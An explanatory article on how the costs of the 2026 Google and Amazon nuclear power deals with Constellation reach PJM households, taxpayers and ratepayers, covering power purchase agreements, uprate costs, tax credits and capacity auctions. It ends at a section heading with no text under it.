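# Who pays for nuclear power bought for AI data centers after the 2026 Google and Amazon deals

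## The two contracts, and how an electricity bill is made up

Data centers that train and run AI systems house thousands of computers and use large amounts of electricity around the clock. In the week to 6 October 2026, two of the biggest data center operators, Amazon and Google, each signed a 20-year contract for nuclear power with Constellation Energy, which has the largest fleet of reactors in the United States. The reactors in both deals feed the grid of PJM Interconnection (PJM), which runs the transmission system and wholesale electricity markets in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. About 67 million people in that area share the grid with the data centers, and their electricity suppliers buy power in the same markets.

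Google says its contract will cost those people nothing. AlHasan AlSammarraie, founder and managing partner of the firm Applab, calls the Google deal a constructive step in his opinion essay *AI's real bottleneck is electricity. Who will pay for it?* (2026), which Al Jazeera published on 30 October and the website nuclear-news reposted. He also argues that households in PJM are, in effect, already paying for data centers' demand, including demand from some that may never open.

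AlSammarraie writes that the price of capacity, the charge for having enough power plants available, hit its regulatory cap in three auctions in a row. He cites an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers added about $29.4 billion to capacity costs over four auctions. He also cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that a typical household could be paying an extra $70 a month by 2028. He reports that Virginia has created a separate rate class for data centers, Ohio has brought in minimum bills and Illinois is debating a law. He adds that federal regulators rejected most of a PJM plan to make large new users bring their own generation, so what Google is doing remains voluntary. He also writes that the contracts run for 20 years, while newer chips could overtake this year's much sooner.

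### What the contracts provide

Both deals are power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy a power plant's output on agreed terms. The definition of "output" varies between PPAs. When Walmart signed one for part of the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois, Constellation (2026) listed the energy, the environmental attributes (the right to claim the power as emissions-free) and the capacity as separate products. Under a PPA of this kind, the plant still supplies the grid and the buyer still draws from it, so they don't need a cable directly connecting them. The contract sets what the buyer owes the plant's owner.

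The new power in both deals comes from uprates, which are upgrades that let an existing reactor produce more electricity. A nuclear plant uses its reactor's heat to make steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. An uprate can increase the heat, convert more of it into electricity, or both. In Google's announcement of its deal, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Amanda Peterson Corio, the company's global head of energy and power, describes the work as modernizing turbines, steam generators and digital controls. Corio (2026) calls Google the "anchor customer" and says its long commitment gives Constellation enough certainty about its revenue to invest.

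Announcements give the size of these projects in megawatts (MW), a measure of how fast a plant can produce electricity. Bills list the energy used over a period, in kilowatt-hours or, for large quantities, megawatt-hours. A plant that runs at 890 MW all year produces about 7.8 million megawatt-hours.

The main terms of both contracts come from the companies' statements. World Nuclear News reports the Amazon terms in *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026) and the Google terms in *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

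| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 |
| Length of the PPA | 20 years | 20 years |
| Plants | Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, two reactors | 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey |
| New capacity | 190 MW, arriving between 2030 and 2032 | 890 MW, the first uprate by 2028 and all of them before the end of 2032 |
| Existing output | 500 MW, which brings the contract to 690 MW | 2,700 MW, under a separate 15-year agreement |
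| Constellation's investment | more than $3 billion | more than $4.3 billion |
| Side agreements | retail electricity supply for Amazon's operations in PJM | a joint search for new generation and storage; a five-year cloud and AI partnership |

Together the uprates come to 1,080 MW, or "almost 1.1 GW" in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026). Most of the power the two companies are buying already comes from existing reactors and other plants. Constellation's news page, *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*, lists 890 MW of new capacity for Google and 190 MW for Amazon, but mentions neither Google's other 2,700 MW nor Amazon's retail contract. The evidence for both is press accounts of what the companies announced. World Nuclear News reports the 2,700 MW, the 15-year term and Constellation's explanation that the Google agreement keeps existing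 plants economically viable. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026), attributes to the companies a total of 3,590 MW, about a quarter of it new, which matches the sum of 890 MW and 2,700 MW. For Amazon, World Nuclear News quotes the announcement's phrase "related retail supply agreement" but doesn't give the agreement's size, price or length.

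The Calvert Cliffs contract could also affect whether the plant, which produces about 40 percent of Maryland's electricity, stays open. The licenses of its two reactors expire in 2034 and 2036, so a 20-year contract cannot run its full term unless the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission renews them. In November 2025, Constellation (2025) offered Maryland a 20-year extension and the 190 MW uprate, about 10 percent of the plant's output, among several projects it might carry out "with customer support". Amazon has since become such a customer, and according to World Nuclear News, Constellation now says Amazon's commitment will help give it the revenue certainty to apply for the renewal.

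The Google projects are spread over more sites. Knapp (2026), in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*, identifies the New Jersey plant as the Salem Generating Station. Constellation will also pay Google for its cloud service and Gemini AI software, which Constellation has chosen to help plan the uprates and run its plants.

Corio writes that Google is giving Constellation the certainty to upgrade 11 reactors "while ensuring other grid customers bear none of the associated costs". The costs in that sentence are those of the upgrades. AlSammarraie's complaint is about what happens to everyone's prices when data centers add demand to a grid that is short of power plants. Google could keep its promise and households could still pay more, depending on how costs reach their bills.

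### The four parts of a bill

Besides taxes and charges for state programs, a household in PJM pays for energy, capacity, transmission and local distribution. Many bills group these under only two headings, supply and delivery, because the supplier combines energy and capacity, and often transmission, into a single price per kilowatt-hour.

Several institutions share control over these charges. PJM decides from minute to minute which power plants run, operates the markets in which they sell, and plans the high-voltage grid, but it owns no plants or lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and PJM needs its approval to change market rules. A state commission sets or approves what utilities charge retail customers. The utility owns the local wires and reads the meter. A load-serving entity buys power for customers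 and passes the cost on to them. For some households this is the utility, and for others it is a competing retail supplier. Constellation owns power plants but is also a retail supplier, so it can sign a retail supply contract with Amazon. Such a supplier typically buys energy and capacity in PJM's markets for the customer and bills the customer for them.

Federal and state regulators have separate authority in disputes over data centers, so a state commission cannot order PJM to lower a wholesale price, and FERC does not decide how a utility divides its local costs between households and a data center.

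Energy is the electricity itself. Plant owners offer their output to PJM at a price, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last offer it needs sets the price for every seller and buyer at that location. Suppose the last plant needed offered its power at $40 per megawatt-hour. If a new data center raises demand enough for PJM to need a plant that offered $55, all buyers at that location pay $55, including the suppliers of households that used no more than the day before. Extra nuclear output pushes the price down, because an operating reactor costs little to run for another hour and its power displaces the most expensive plant on the list. A deal that brings both a reactor upgrade and a new data center therefore pushes the energy price both ways, and the net effect depends on the size and timing of each.

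Suppliers usually buy much of their power in advance, so these hourly swings affect household bills only later, as an average, when the suppliers' contracts come up for renewal.

Capacity is a commitment to be able to supply power when the grid needs it, and plants are paid for it separately from the electricity they sell. PJM buys most of it in a capacity auction, formally the Base Residual Auction, for a future year that runs from June to May. It forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin, and buys enough commitments to cover the total. PJM credits each plant only with the output it considers dependable when the risk of a power shortage is greatest, which is called the plant's accredited capacity, or UCAP. If PJM credited the Calvert Cliffs uprate at 95 percent, for example, the 190 MW would count as about 180 MW in the auction. A solar farm of the same size would count for much less,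 because demand can be highest when the sun is down.

PJM quotes the price in dollars per megawatt per day and charges each load-serving entity according to its customers' share of peak demand. Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show how this works:

- At a price of $200, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) of the peak accounts for 60 cents a day, or $18 over a 30-day month.
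- If the price rises to $300, the same household accounts for 90 cents a day, or $27 a month.
- A data center with a peak of 300 MW would owe about $33 million a year at the higher price.

The data center in this example pays a great deal for its own capacity. But if its arrival raised the price from $200 to $300, its payment does not cover the extra $9 a month on the household's bill. AlSammarraie says households are already paying in this way. The extra charge can begin before a data center uses any power, because the auction relies on a forecast.

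Transmission is the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. Its owners, mostly utilities, recover their costs through rates that FERC regulates. Within each utility's area, the rules generally divide those costs in proportion to peak demand, while PJM spreads part of the cost of the largest regional lines over a wider group. Much of the argument over data centers is about cost allocation, the rules that decide which customers pay for a shared cost.

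A new data center does not always raise this part of the bill. For example, if an area's transmission network costs $500 million a year and its peak demand is 10,000 MW, customers pay $50,000 a year for each megawatt of peak demand. If the existing lines can serve a new 500 MW data center, the same $500 million is divided over 10,500 MW and the rate falls to about $47,600. If the utility has to build new lines that cost $25 million a year, the rate stays at $50,000. If the new lines cost more than that, other customers start to pay more. Utilities can therefore truthfully say that large customers help to spread fixed costs, but the effect on a particular bill also depends on the cost of any new lines.

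Local distribution is the network of poles, lower-voltage wires and transformers that brings power to the street. The state commission sets the price of distribution in a rate case, a formal proceeding in which the utility presents its costs and the commission decides how much the utility may recover, what return it may earn, and which classes of customer will pay. The largest data centers often connect directly to high-voltage lines and use little of the local network, so distribution is usually the part of the bill they affect least. The charge can still rise if a utility builds a substation or other equipment for a data center and the commission lets it recover some of the cost from all customers.

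### Who owns the power plants

How a power plant's costs reach household bills depends on the state. In Illinois, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, where the reactors in the two deals are located, generators compete. The local utility delivers power but generally does not own the plants, and the state commission does not set the price a plant receives. Constellation earns market or contract prices. If an uprate costs more than expected, Constellation cannot ask a state commission to add the difference to household bills. The company and its shareholders initially bear the overrun, unless the contract with the buyer provides otherwise.

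In other states the utility owns the plants as well as the wires. The commission reviews what the utility spends on a plant. If it approves the spending, the utility can recover the money from its customers over many years, plus a return for investors. Households in such a state therefore help pay for a reactor upgrade through their bills unless somebody else agrees to cover it. Georgia, which is outside PJM, works this way. Google made its agreement there with the utility, Georgia Power, to support uprates of around 96 MW at the Vogtle and Hatch plants.

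States within PJM follow different models. Virginia belongs to PJM, and its largest utility owns power plants whose costs the state commission reviews. Customers of such a utility have some protection when the capacity price jumps, because the utility's plants earn the higher price that its customers owe. Households in Maryland or New Jersey have no comparable offset, because their suppliers pay the market price and pass it on, while the extra revenue goes to the plants' owners. A price rise that hurts a household in Baltimore can therefore benefit Constellation, the seller in the Google and Amazon deals, at least for reactor output it has not already sold at a fixed price.

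The question of who pays has at least three possible answers. The technology company pays the contract price for its nuclear power and, like any other customer, the charges on its own electricity bills. Other ratepayers, meaning everyone else with an electricity bill but here mainly households and ordinary businesses, may pay through any of the four parts described above. Corio's assurance is addressed to this group.

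It does not mention taxpayers, who can carry part of the cost without any of it appearing on an electricity bill. One way is through tax credits. When Constellation announced new turbines for its Braidwood and Byron plants in Illinois in 2023, it said that a federal credit for new carbon-free electricity "helps make these investments economic". Another way is through public lending. In the Google announcement, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, presented the collaboration as a model of investment "funded by private entities". Less than three weeks later, on 26 October, the federal government offered the company a loan of up to $5 billion for uprates and modernization at its reactors in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026). Those are three of the four states in the two deals,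 so the loan could finance some of the same work. The commitment is conditional, and a loan costs the public much less than a grant of the same size because the borrower has to repay it. Taxpayers bear the risk of default and the cost of any discount on the interest a private lender would have charged.

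## What Google and Amazon pay for, and how much new power results

News accounts differ on who pays for the Google upgrades. Crain's, a business newspaper, describes Google as "bankrolling" the $4.3 billion of work (quoted in Miller 2026, *Roundup*). Knapp writes that Google will help finance it. World Nuclear News reports the same sum as new investment by Constellation.

These descriptions can all fit one arrangement, in which Constellation orders the turbines and pays the contractors, and Google's payments repay it later. Google promises to buy the extra output for 20 years, which gives Constellation a future income it can show to lenders and shareholders. The companies have not announced any payment by Google before the new power flows, so "funding" seems to mean a promise to buy.

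Before that income starts, Constellation needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for any uprate that raises a reactor's heat output. The commission's calendar listed one such application from Constellation for late 2026, for an unnamed reactor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*. The plant must then shut down while crews replace the equipment. James Krellenstein, who runs the nuclear start-up Alva Energy, said in Plumer and Elliott's *A New Trend in Nuclear Energy* (2026) that a major upgrade can stop a plant for months. If a 1,000 MW reactor loses 60 days of production at a market price of $50 per megawatt-hour, its owner forgoes $72 million in revenue.

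Under most power purchase agreements, the buyer pays only for power the plant delivers, so the owner pays for cost overruns and loses revenue if the plant is delayed. Many contracts also let the buyer collect damages or cancel if the owner misses a deadline. Others let the price rise with construction costs, which moves part of the risk to the buyer. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these terms Google and Amazon accepted.

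### How the payments work

The two main kinds of PPA are physical and financial. In a physical PPA, the seller supplies power to the buyer or the buyer's retail supplier through PJM's accounts. In a financial PPA, the plant still sells its power to PJM and the data center still buys its power as usual, but one company pays the other the difference between the market price and the agreed price.

Suppose Google and Constellation agreed on $80 per megawatt-hour under a financial contract. This number is only for illustration.

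- When the market price is $50, PJM pays the plant $50 and Google adds $30.
- When the market price is $95, PJM pays the plant $95 and Constellation gives $15 back to Google.

Constellation ends up with $80 either way. Google also pays $80 in total, as long as its data center buys the same amount of power at the same market price. It pays $50 plus $30 when the market price is $50, and $95 minus $15 when the price is $95. The contract protects both companies from price swings. Other buyers, such as a household's supplier, have no part in the settlement and still pay $50 or $95.

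The protection is weaker when the plant and the data center are far apart, because PJM's prices vary by location. If power costs $35 near a reactor in Illinois and $50 near a data center in Virginia, Google pays $50 for its electricity and $45 to Constellation, or $95 in total. Contracts usually name the location whose price is used to calculate the payment, which determines who carries this risk.

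The contract needs a separate clause on who gets the capacity. At the earlier example price of $300 per megawatt per day, and with PJM crediting 95 percent of the 890 MW, the Google uprates would earn about $93 million a year in the capacity market, or roughly $13 for each megawatt-hour they produce. If Google bought the capacity as well as the energy, it can use that revenue to offset its data centers' capacity charges. If Constellation kept the capacity, it can accept a lower price for the energy.

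The buyer may also receive the power's environmental attributes, as one certificate per megawatt-hour. A tracking system records who owns each certificate, and the owner retires it when it claims those attributes so that nobody else can use it. The attributes were a large part of what Microsoft wanted from its 2024 contract to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation, which plans to restart the reactor in 2028, said this would add about 835 MW to the grid. Microsoft intends to use the output to match its data centers' consumption in PJM with carbon-free power.

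Plumer and Elliott report that Google's price is undisclosed. The companies' announcements also leave out the following:

- whether the price rises over time
- how the parties divide capacity revenue and tax credits
- which location's market price they use
- what happens if an uprate comes late, costs more or produces less than planned

The same gaps exist for Amazon, whose price is not public either.

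Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, told Plumer and Elliott that uprates need "a different price point than the market trades at", which means Google is paying a premium. A federal contract offers a rough comparison. RTO Insider's *Feds Boost Constellation Nuclear Plans with $840M PPA* reports that the government agreed to buy more than 10 million megawatt-hours from Constellation, partly to help fund reactor upgrades. At $840 million, that is a little under $84 per megawatt-hour. The contract serves government buildings and may bundle different products, so it shows only that a customer has accepted a price in this range.

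### What an uprate costs

Adding 890 MW for $4.3 billion costs about $4,800 per kilowatt. To compare this with an electricity price, we need to spread the cost over the power generated. If Constellation and its lenders recover the money in equal annual payments over 20 years and earn 8 percent a year on the amount not yet recovered, the payments are about $438 million a year. If the added capacity produces 92 percent of its theoretical maximum, it generates 7.17 million megawatt-hours a year, and the capital cost is about $61 per megawatt-hour.

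None of those assumptions comes from the contract, and changing them moves the answer a good deal.

| Assumption changed | Capital cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| None: 8 percent return, 20 years, 92 percent output | $61 |
| 6 percent return | $52 |
| 10 percent return | $70 |
| Work costs 20 percent more than planned | $73 |
| Added capacity runs at 85 percent of its maximum | $66 |

The calculation leaves out running costs, taxes, interest during construction and revenue lost while the reactors are shut. Fuel might add about $6. Few other running costs should rise much, since the plant already has its operators and guards. The price could also be lower, because a reactor may keep running after Google's 20 years end, and Constellation may be willing to recover part of its investment from later sales. A price of $80 would be plausible on these numbers, but so would $65 or $95.

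The weaker output in the last row is possible. Koroush Shirvan, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, told Plumer and Elliott that some plants have had operating trouble after uprates. Running at higher power puts more wear on equipment, and a plant that stops more often for maintenance can produce less in total.

The cost per kilowatt looks similar across the sites. Miller quotes Crain's figures of $2 billion for 450 MW at four Illinois plants, or about $4,400 per kilowatt. That leaves $2.3 billion for the 440 MW in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, or about $5,200 per kilowatt. Knapp reports that 97 MW of this will come from Salem, where Constellation owns 43 percent and the energy company PSEG owns the rest. It is unclear whether the 97 MW is the whole increase at Salem or only Constellation's share.

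The same division is misleading for Amazon. Dividing the $3 billion investment at Calvert Cliffs by 190 MW gives almost $15,800 per kilowatt, more than three times the Google figure. An uprate would make little sense at that price, which is about what the two newest reactors in Georgia cost per kilowatt ($35 billion for some 2,200 MW).

The $3 billion covers much more than the uprate. Constellation (2026) describes the Amazon agreement as supporting "continued investment in and expansion of" the plant, and its 2025 offer to Maryland listed the license extension and the uprate as separate projects. Some of the spending serves both projects. Constellation (2025) said that about $100 million of electrical and equipment work at Calvert Cliffs would prepare the plant for license renewal and for higher output. Mirza (2026), in *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*,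 puts the plant's present size at 1,790 MW. Over the enlarged plant's 1,980 MW, the investment is about $1,500 per kilowatt, but the cost of the uprate alone can't be calculated because Constellation has not published a breakdown of the spending.

The investment also supports output that Amazon isn't buying. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon nuclear power deal unlocks $3bn Maryland investment*, reports that Amazon has secured 690 MW from Calvert Cliffs, which would be about 35 percent of the enlarged plant's capacity. Constellation can sell the rest to other buyers.

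### What taxpayers and ratepayers contribute

The federal government supports these reactors with separate tax breaks for the electricity they already produce and for added capacity.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a tax credit for power generated by existing reactors from 2024 through 2032. A plant that meets federal wage rules can receive up to $15 per megawatt-hour. The credit shrinks by 80 cents for every dollar of revenue above $25 per megawatt-hour, so a reactor that earns $35 gets $7, and one that earns $43.75 or more gets nothing. These amounts are before inflation adjustments. The credit works like a price floor for reactor owners and costs taxpayers little or nothing when market prices are high. If a tech company pays well above $25 for existing output, that should also reduce the credit, since the law counts the plant's receipts.

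For new output, the same law lets the owner choose between a production credit of about $30 per megawatt-hour for ten years and an investment credit of 30 percent of the qualifying cost. These rates apply to projects that meet the wage and apprenticeship rules. An old reactor can qualify only for capacity it adds after 2024, so the Google and Amazon uprates fit the basic definition, but the 2,700 MW and 500 MW of existing output do not. A 2025 budget law ended these credits early for most new wind and solar projects. It kept the full credits for nuclear projects that start construction by the end of 2033, with new restrictions on foreign ownership and suppliers.

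If all $4.3 billion qualified for the investment credit, taxpayers would contribute about $1.3 billion, and the capital cost in the worked example would fall from $61 to about $43. The production credit would be worth about $215 million a year, or about $2.2 billion over the ten years. A large federal contribution is likely with either credit, but the companies have not said which one Constellation will claim or whether Google's price already reflects it.

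Federal loans lower the cost of borrowing. If public lending cut the overall return that Constellation needs from 8 to 7 percent, the capital cost would fall by about $4.50 per megawatt-hour. Constellation's conditional loan follows a similar one for its competitor Vistra. The Energy Department said on 5 October that it would lend Vistra $4.2 billion for uprates at three plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio. According to *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* (2026), those uprates will add 433 MW, and Meta has signed a long-term contract for power from Vistra's plants. The loan equals about $9,700 per kilowatt of new capacity, so either it also covers other work at the plants or Vistra's uprates cost about twice as much as Constellation's.

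State support came from electricity bills rather than taxes, and it is ending.

| State | Plants in the two deals | Support from ratepayers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Quad Cities | Zero emission credits, a payment for each megawatt-hour | June 2017 to May 2027 |
| Illinois | Braidwood and Byron | Carbon mitigation credits, which top up or claw back revenue | June 2022 to May 2027 |
| Illinois | LaSalle | None under these programs | |
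| New Jersey | Salem | Zero emission certificates, about $10 per megawatt-hour | April 2019 to May 2025 |

New Jersey customers paid for their program through a charge of 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.60 a month for a household that used 650 kilowatt-hours. Pennsylvania's legislature debated similar help in 2019 but did not pass it.

The later Illinois program sets a target revenue for each plant of between about $30 and $35 per megawatt-hour. Customers of the utility ComEd make up the difference when market revenue is lower and receive a refund when it is higher, as happened in 2022. The program and its refunds end in May 2027, so the plants' owner will then keep whatever the market or a tech company pays above the target.

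All of this support will end before the first Google uprate starts. Ratepayers in Illinois and New Jersey helped keep some of these reactors open in earlier years, when their owners said they were losing money. Without that help, fewer of them might be left to upgrade today. But those payments were for past output, and Google's statement about the cost of the upgrades does not depend on them.

### Counting new and existing output

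Only about a quarter of the power in the Google and Amazon deals is new. In other nuclear contracts Constellation has signed, the share of power that is new ranges from almost none to all of it.

Constellation (2025) announced a 20-year contract with Meta for 1,121 MW from its Clinton plant in Illinois, with a 30 MW uprate. The American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* describes a further 920 MW of long-term contracts, all starting between 2029 and 2032. Dominguez named only one of the customers, Walmart, which is buying 176 MW from the Dresden plant. About 890 MW of the 920 MW is existing output, unrelated to Google's uprates of the same size.

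| Buyer | Total contracted | New or restored output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3,590 MW | 890 MW | 25 percent |
| Amazon | 690 MW | 190 MW | 28 percent |
| Meta, at Clinton | 1,121 MW | 30 MW | 3 percent |
| Walmart and unnamed buyers | 920 MW | about 30 MW | 3 percent |
| Microsoft, at Three Mile Island | 835 MW | 835 MW | 100 percent |

A contract for existing output takes no power away from the grid. Imagine an area with 10,500 MW of power plants, including a 1,000 MW reactor, and a peak demand of 10,000 MW. A tech company signs a contract for everything the reactor produces. The reactor runs as it did the day before, the area still has 10,500 MW of plants, and the spare margin is still 500 MW. Only the payments have changed. (Wiring a data center directly to a reactor raises other problems, covered later.)

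Now the company opens a 1,000 MW data center in the area, which raises peak demand to 11,000 MW and leaves the area 500 MW short. The shortage would be the same without the contract for existing nuclear output. If the deal also brings a 100 MW uprate, the shortage falls to 400 MW. So Constellation is right that the Google agreement takes no resources off the grid, and critics are also right that data centers use up the grid's spare supply.

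Long contracts can still raise prices for other buyers. Constellation also sells power in advance to the suppliers of households and businesses. If it promises 2,700 MW to Google for 15 years, suppliers who want a fixed price must find another seller and may pay more. If Google also gets the certificates, other customers can no longer claim that clean power as theirs, though the plants' emissions don't change.

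The argument for counting existing output is that a reactor might close without the contract. The Three Mile Island unit that Microsoft is paying to restart was shut down in 2019, when it could not cover its costs. According to Utility Dive, Dominguez argues that Meta looked at that history, asked why anyone had let "such a valuable plant" close, and concluded that supporting the relicensing and expansion of existing plants was "just as impactful as finding new sources of energy". A closure removes about a thousand megawatts at once, which is more than all of Google's uprates will add. Keeping a working reactor open also costs much less than building a new one.

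Clinton shows this argument at its best. When Meta signed, the plant's license was due to expire in April 2027, as World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal* reported, and its state credits were due to end the next month. Meta's payments begin in June 2027. A private buyer steps in where Illinois ratepayers stop paying, and it supports a 20-year extension. (Clinton belongs to a neighboring grid, so it adds nothing to PJM's own supply.)

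Critics can reply that a deal saves a reactor only if the reactor would otherwise have closed. PJM is short of power plants, its capacity price has reached the cap three times in a row, and reactor owners have a federal price floor through 2032. Few owners would close a working reactor in such a market. Paying for output that would have existed anyway helps the plant's owner but doesn't add supply to the grid for the buyer's data centers.

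Amazon's contract comes before Constellation's decision on whether to renew the Calvert Cliffs licenses. Renewal takes money and years of preparation. Constellation might well have renewed them anyway at today's prices, but the contract makes that much more likely. Google's 2,700 MW agreement is harder to credit with keeping plants open, because the companies have not said which plants would close without it. Quad Cities, one of the plants in Google's uprate deal, does face a deadline, since its licenses expire in December 2032 unless the regulator renews them again.

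Even at Calvert Cliffs, the benefit of keeping the plant open begins in 2034, when the first license expires. Until then, the reactors are licensed to run with or without Amazon, so existing output adds no new supply in the years when PJM expects its power shortage to be worst.

Constellation had planned some uprates before Google signed. It announced its turbine project at Braidwood and Byron in 2023, and Google's deal includes both plants. Corio does not say whether the 890 MW of new output includes any from those earlier plans. If it does, Google's contract made that part more secure but did not cause it.

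### The years before the uprates arrive

New data centers can open before the uprates, which will arrive in stages from 2028 to 2032.

Constellation has not published a schedule for each reactor, so the table below assumes that Google's 890 MW arrives in five equal steps from 2028 to 2032 and Amazon's 190 MW in three equal steps from 2030. The first of its two comparisons also assumes that Google and Amazon together add 1,080 MW of demand in 2027, the same amount the uprates will eventually supply. Neither company has said how much demand it will add in PJM, so that figure is used only to isolate the effect of the delay.

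The other comparison is with data center growth across all of PJM. *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* reports that PJM expects AI to add about 30,000 MW to peak demand by 2030. PJM's 2025 forecast has a similar figure for growth from 2024 to 2030, an average of 5,000 MW a year. The table starts at the end of 2026 and uses the cautious assumption that there is no growth after 2030.

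| End of year | Uprates running | Gap if the two buyers add 1,080 MW in 2027 | Gap against growth across PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 MW | 1,080 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 2028 | 180 MW | 900 MW | 9,820 MW |
| 2029 | 360 MW | 720 MW | 14,640 MW |
| 2030 | 600 MW | 480 MW | 19,400 MW |
| 2031 | 840 MW | 240 MW | 19,160 MW |
| 2032 | 1,080 MW | 0 MW | 18,920 MW |

The third column shows that the uprates can fall short of the data centers' demand for years even if the two match exactly in 2032. The gaps add up to about 3,400 MW for one year, which is more than the uprates would produce in three years at full output. Other plants have to supply that power, in a market the data centers share with other customers. The gap would be smaller if the two companies opened their data centers gradually, and larger if they added more than 1,080 MW.

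The last column leaves out every other new power plant and the plants that will close, so it doesn't forecast blackouts. It also compares two companies' uprates with the whole industry's demand, which shows the scale fairly, though it is a harsh test of the two companies. Adding the Three Mile Island restart and Vistra's uprates would bring the new nuclear supply to about 2,350 MW, or about 12 percent of the 20,000 MW of growth assumed here. PJM was already 6,831 MW short of its target in its 2026 auction.

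Plumer and Elliott cite estimates that more uprates could eventually add 6,000 to 8,000 MW across the whole United States. Even 8,000 MW is little more than a quarter of the growth that PJM expects from AI.

Constellation has started to offer contracts that combine power from existing reactors with new batteries, other new generation and demand response, which means paying customers to use less when the grid is under strain (Martucci 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). Batteries and demand response could arrive sooner than reactor upgrades because they usually take much less time to set up, and they are most useful in the few hours when demand peaks. Google's agreement with Constellation commits the companies to evaluate such projects, starting with PJM, but not to build any particular amount.

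An uprate can also slightly widen the gap before narrowing it, because a reactor that shuts down for several months of work supplies no power during that time. Owners usually schedule the work for spring or autumn, when demand is low, and combine it with refueling. An outage that ran into the summer would cost everyone more.

### Whether other customers pay for the uprates

Corio's statement that other customers bear none of the costs is mostly convincing if it refers to construction costs. Generators compete in the states where these reactors are located, so Constellation has no regulated rate to which it could add the $4.3 billion. Google's separate agreement in Georgia has to be assessed differently because a regulated utility is doing the work there.

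Depending on what Google's contract includes, a household's supplier might buy some of the new output or its capacity through PJM's markets, which would help Constellation recover its investment. But the household would be paying the market price for power it uses, as it does with any other plant, and the extra supply would tend to lower that price. This would hardly be a subsidy for Google's uprates. A later section explains the separate rules for the cost of any grid work needed to carry the extra output.

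Tax credits are a stronger objection. On the assumptions above, they could cover more than a quarter of the cost, and most people who pay electricity bills also pay taxes. The objection doesn't apply to Corio's wording, which refers to "grid customers". But the public would still pay part of the cost if Constellation claims the credits, which it has strong reason to do.

Outsiders also can't check Google's claim that its price covers the cost, because the contract is secret. Dominguez has said that Google pays more than the market price, which supports the claim. Constellation's decision to go ahead supports it too, because the company would be risking its shareholders' money if the price didn't cover the cost.

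Corio also makes a broader claim in the same post, that Google brings new capacity to US grids "at no cost to other ratepayers". That claim depends on how Google's own demand affects prices. If Google opened 1,000 MW of data centers in PJM in 2027 and paid the full cost of the uprates, only about 360 MW of its new nuclear capacity would be running at the end of 2029 on the schedule assumed above. The other 640 MW would have to come from a market that is already short of supply, which would raise prices for every customer whose supplier buys there. None of that extra money would go toward the uprates, so household bills could rise even if the narrower claim were true.

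## How data center demand affects capacity prices

PJM buys capacity for almost everyone on its grid in a single auction, and the price is usually the same for all of them. A data center can therefore raise a household's capacity charge even if it pays its own share in full. The size of the increase depends on how PJM turns a demand forecast into a price.

### How the auction works

PJM normally holds each capacity auction about three years before the period it covers, though it has held recent ones closer to that period. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, explains the steps in the auction.

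PJM first forecasts peak demand, using statistical models based on past consumption, weather, economic growth and trends such as the spread of electric cars. It adds most new data centers separately, because past consumption can't be used to predict the opening of a 500 MW building. Utilities tell PJM which large loads they expect, and PJM checks the figures before adding them to the forecast.

PJM recently tightened this step. A new load of 50 MW or more now counts as firm only if the customer has made a financial commitment and has an obligation or commitment covering electric service, construction or long-term supply. PJM may leave projects that don't meet this test out of the auction forecast. It has also hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to check the utilities' figures with an independent forecast.

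PJM then decides how much capacity to aim for. Its standard is that demand should exceed supply on no more than one day in ten years, on average. A computer model tests different reserve levels across 40,300 simulated years, using 31 years of weather records, until it finds the level that meets the standard. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives the inputs for the auction held in July 2026:

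- The forecast peak was 165,954 MW.
- A 20 percent reserve brought this to about 199,100 MW of installed capacity.
- Plants get credit for about 78 percent of their installed capacity on average, so the target was 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

The target is lower than the peak because PJM bases a plant's credit on the riskiest hours, which are not always the hours of highest demand. A few utilities that arrange all their capacity outside the auction covered 10,864 MW of the target, which left 145,149 MW for PJM to buy in the auction.

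PJM pays more for capacity when it is scarce and less when it is plentiful, following a demand curve set in advance. It pays the top price if available capacity is 99 percent of the target or less, half the top price at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent. Between these points, the price falls in a straight line. The top price comes from a formula based on the cost of building a new gas turbine plant, minus most of what the plant would earn by selling electricity.

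In 2006, FERC accepted a sloping demand curve for capacity to replace a fixed requirement. It expected the change to steady prices, which would make new plants cheaper to finance, and to reduce what owners could gain by withholding capacity.

Plant owners then submit offers with the lowest price they would accept for a year's commitment. Most existing plants have to take part, and PJM limits what their owners can ask when a few companies control too much of the supply, as happened across the region in July 2026. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant receives the price at that point, even if its owner offered it for $0. The price can be higher in an area if power lines can't bring in enough capacity.

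Finally, PJM charges each load-serving entity the auction price for the capacity its customers need.

### Why a small increase in demand matters

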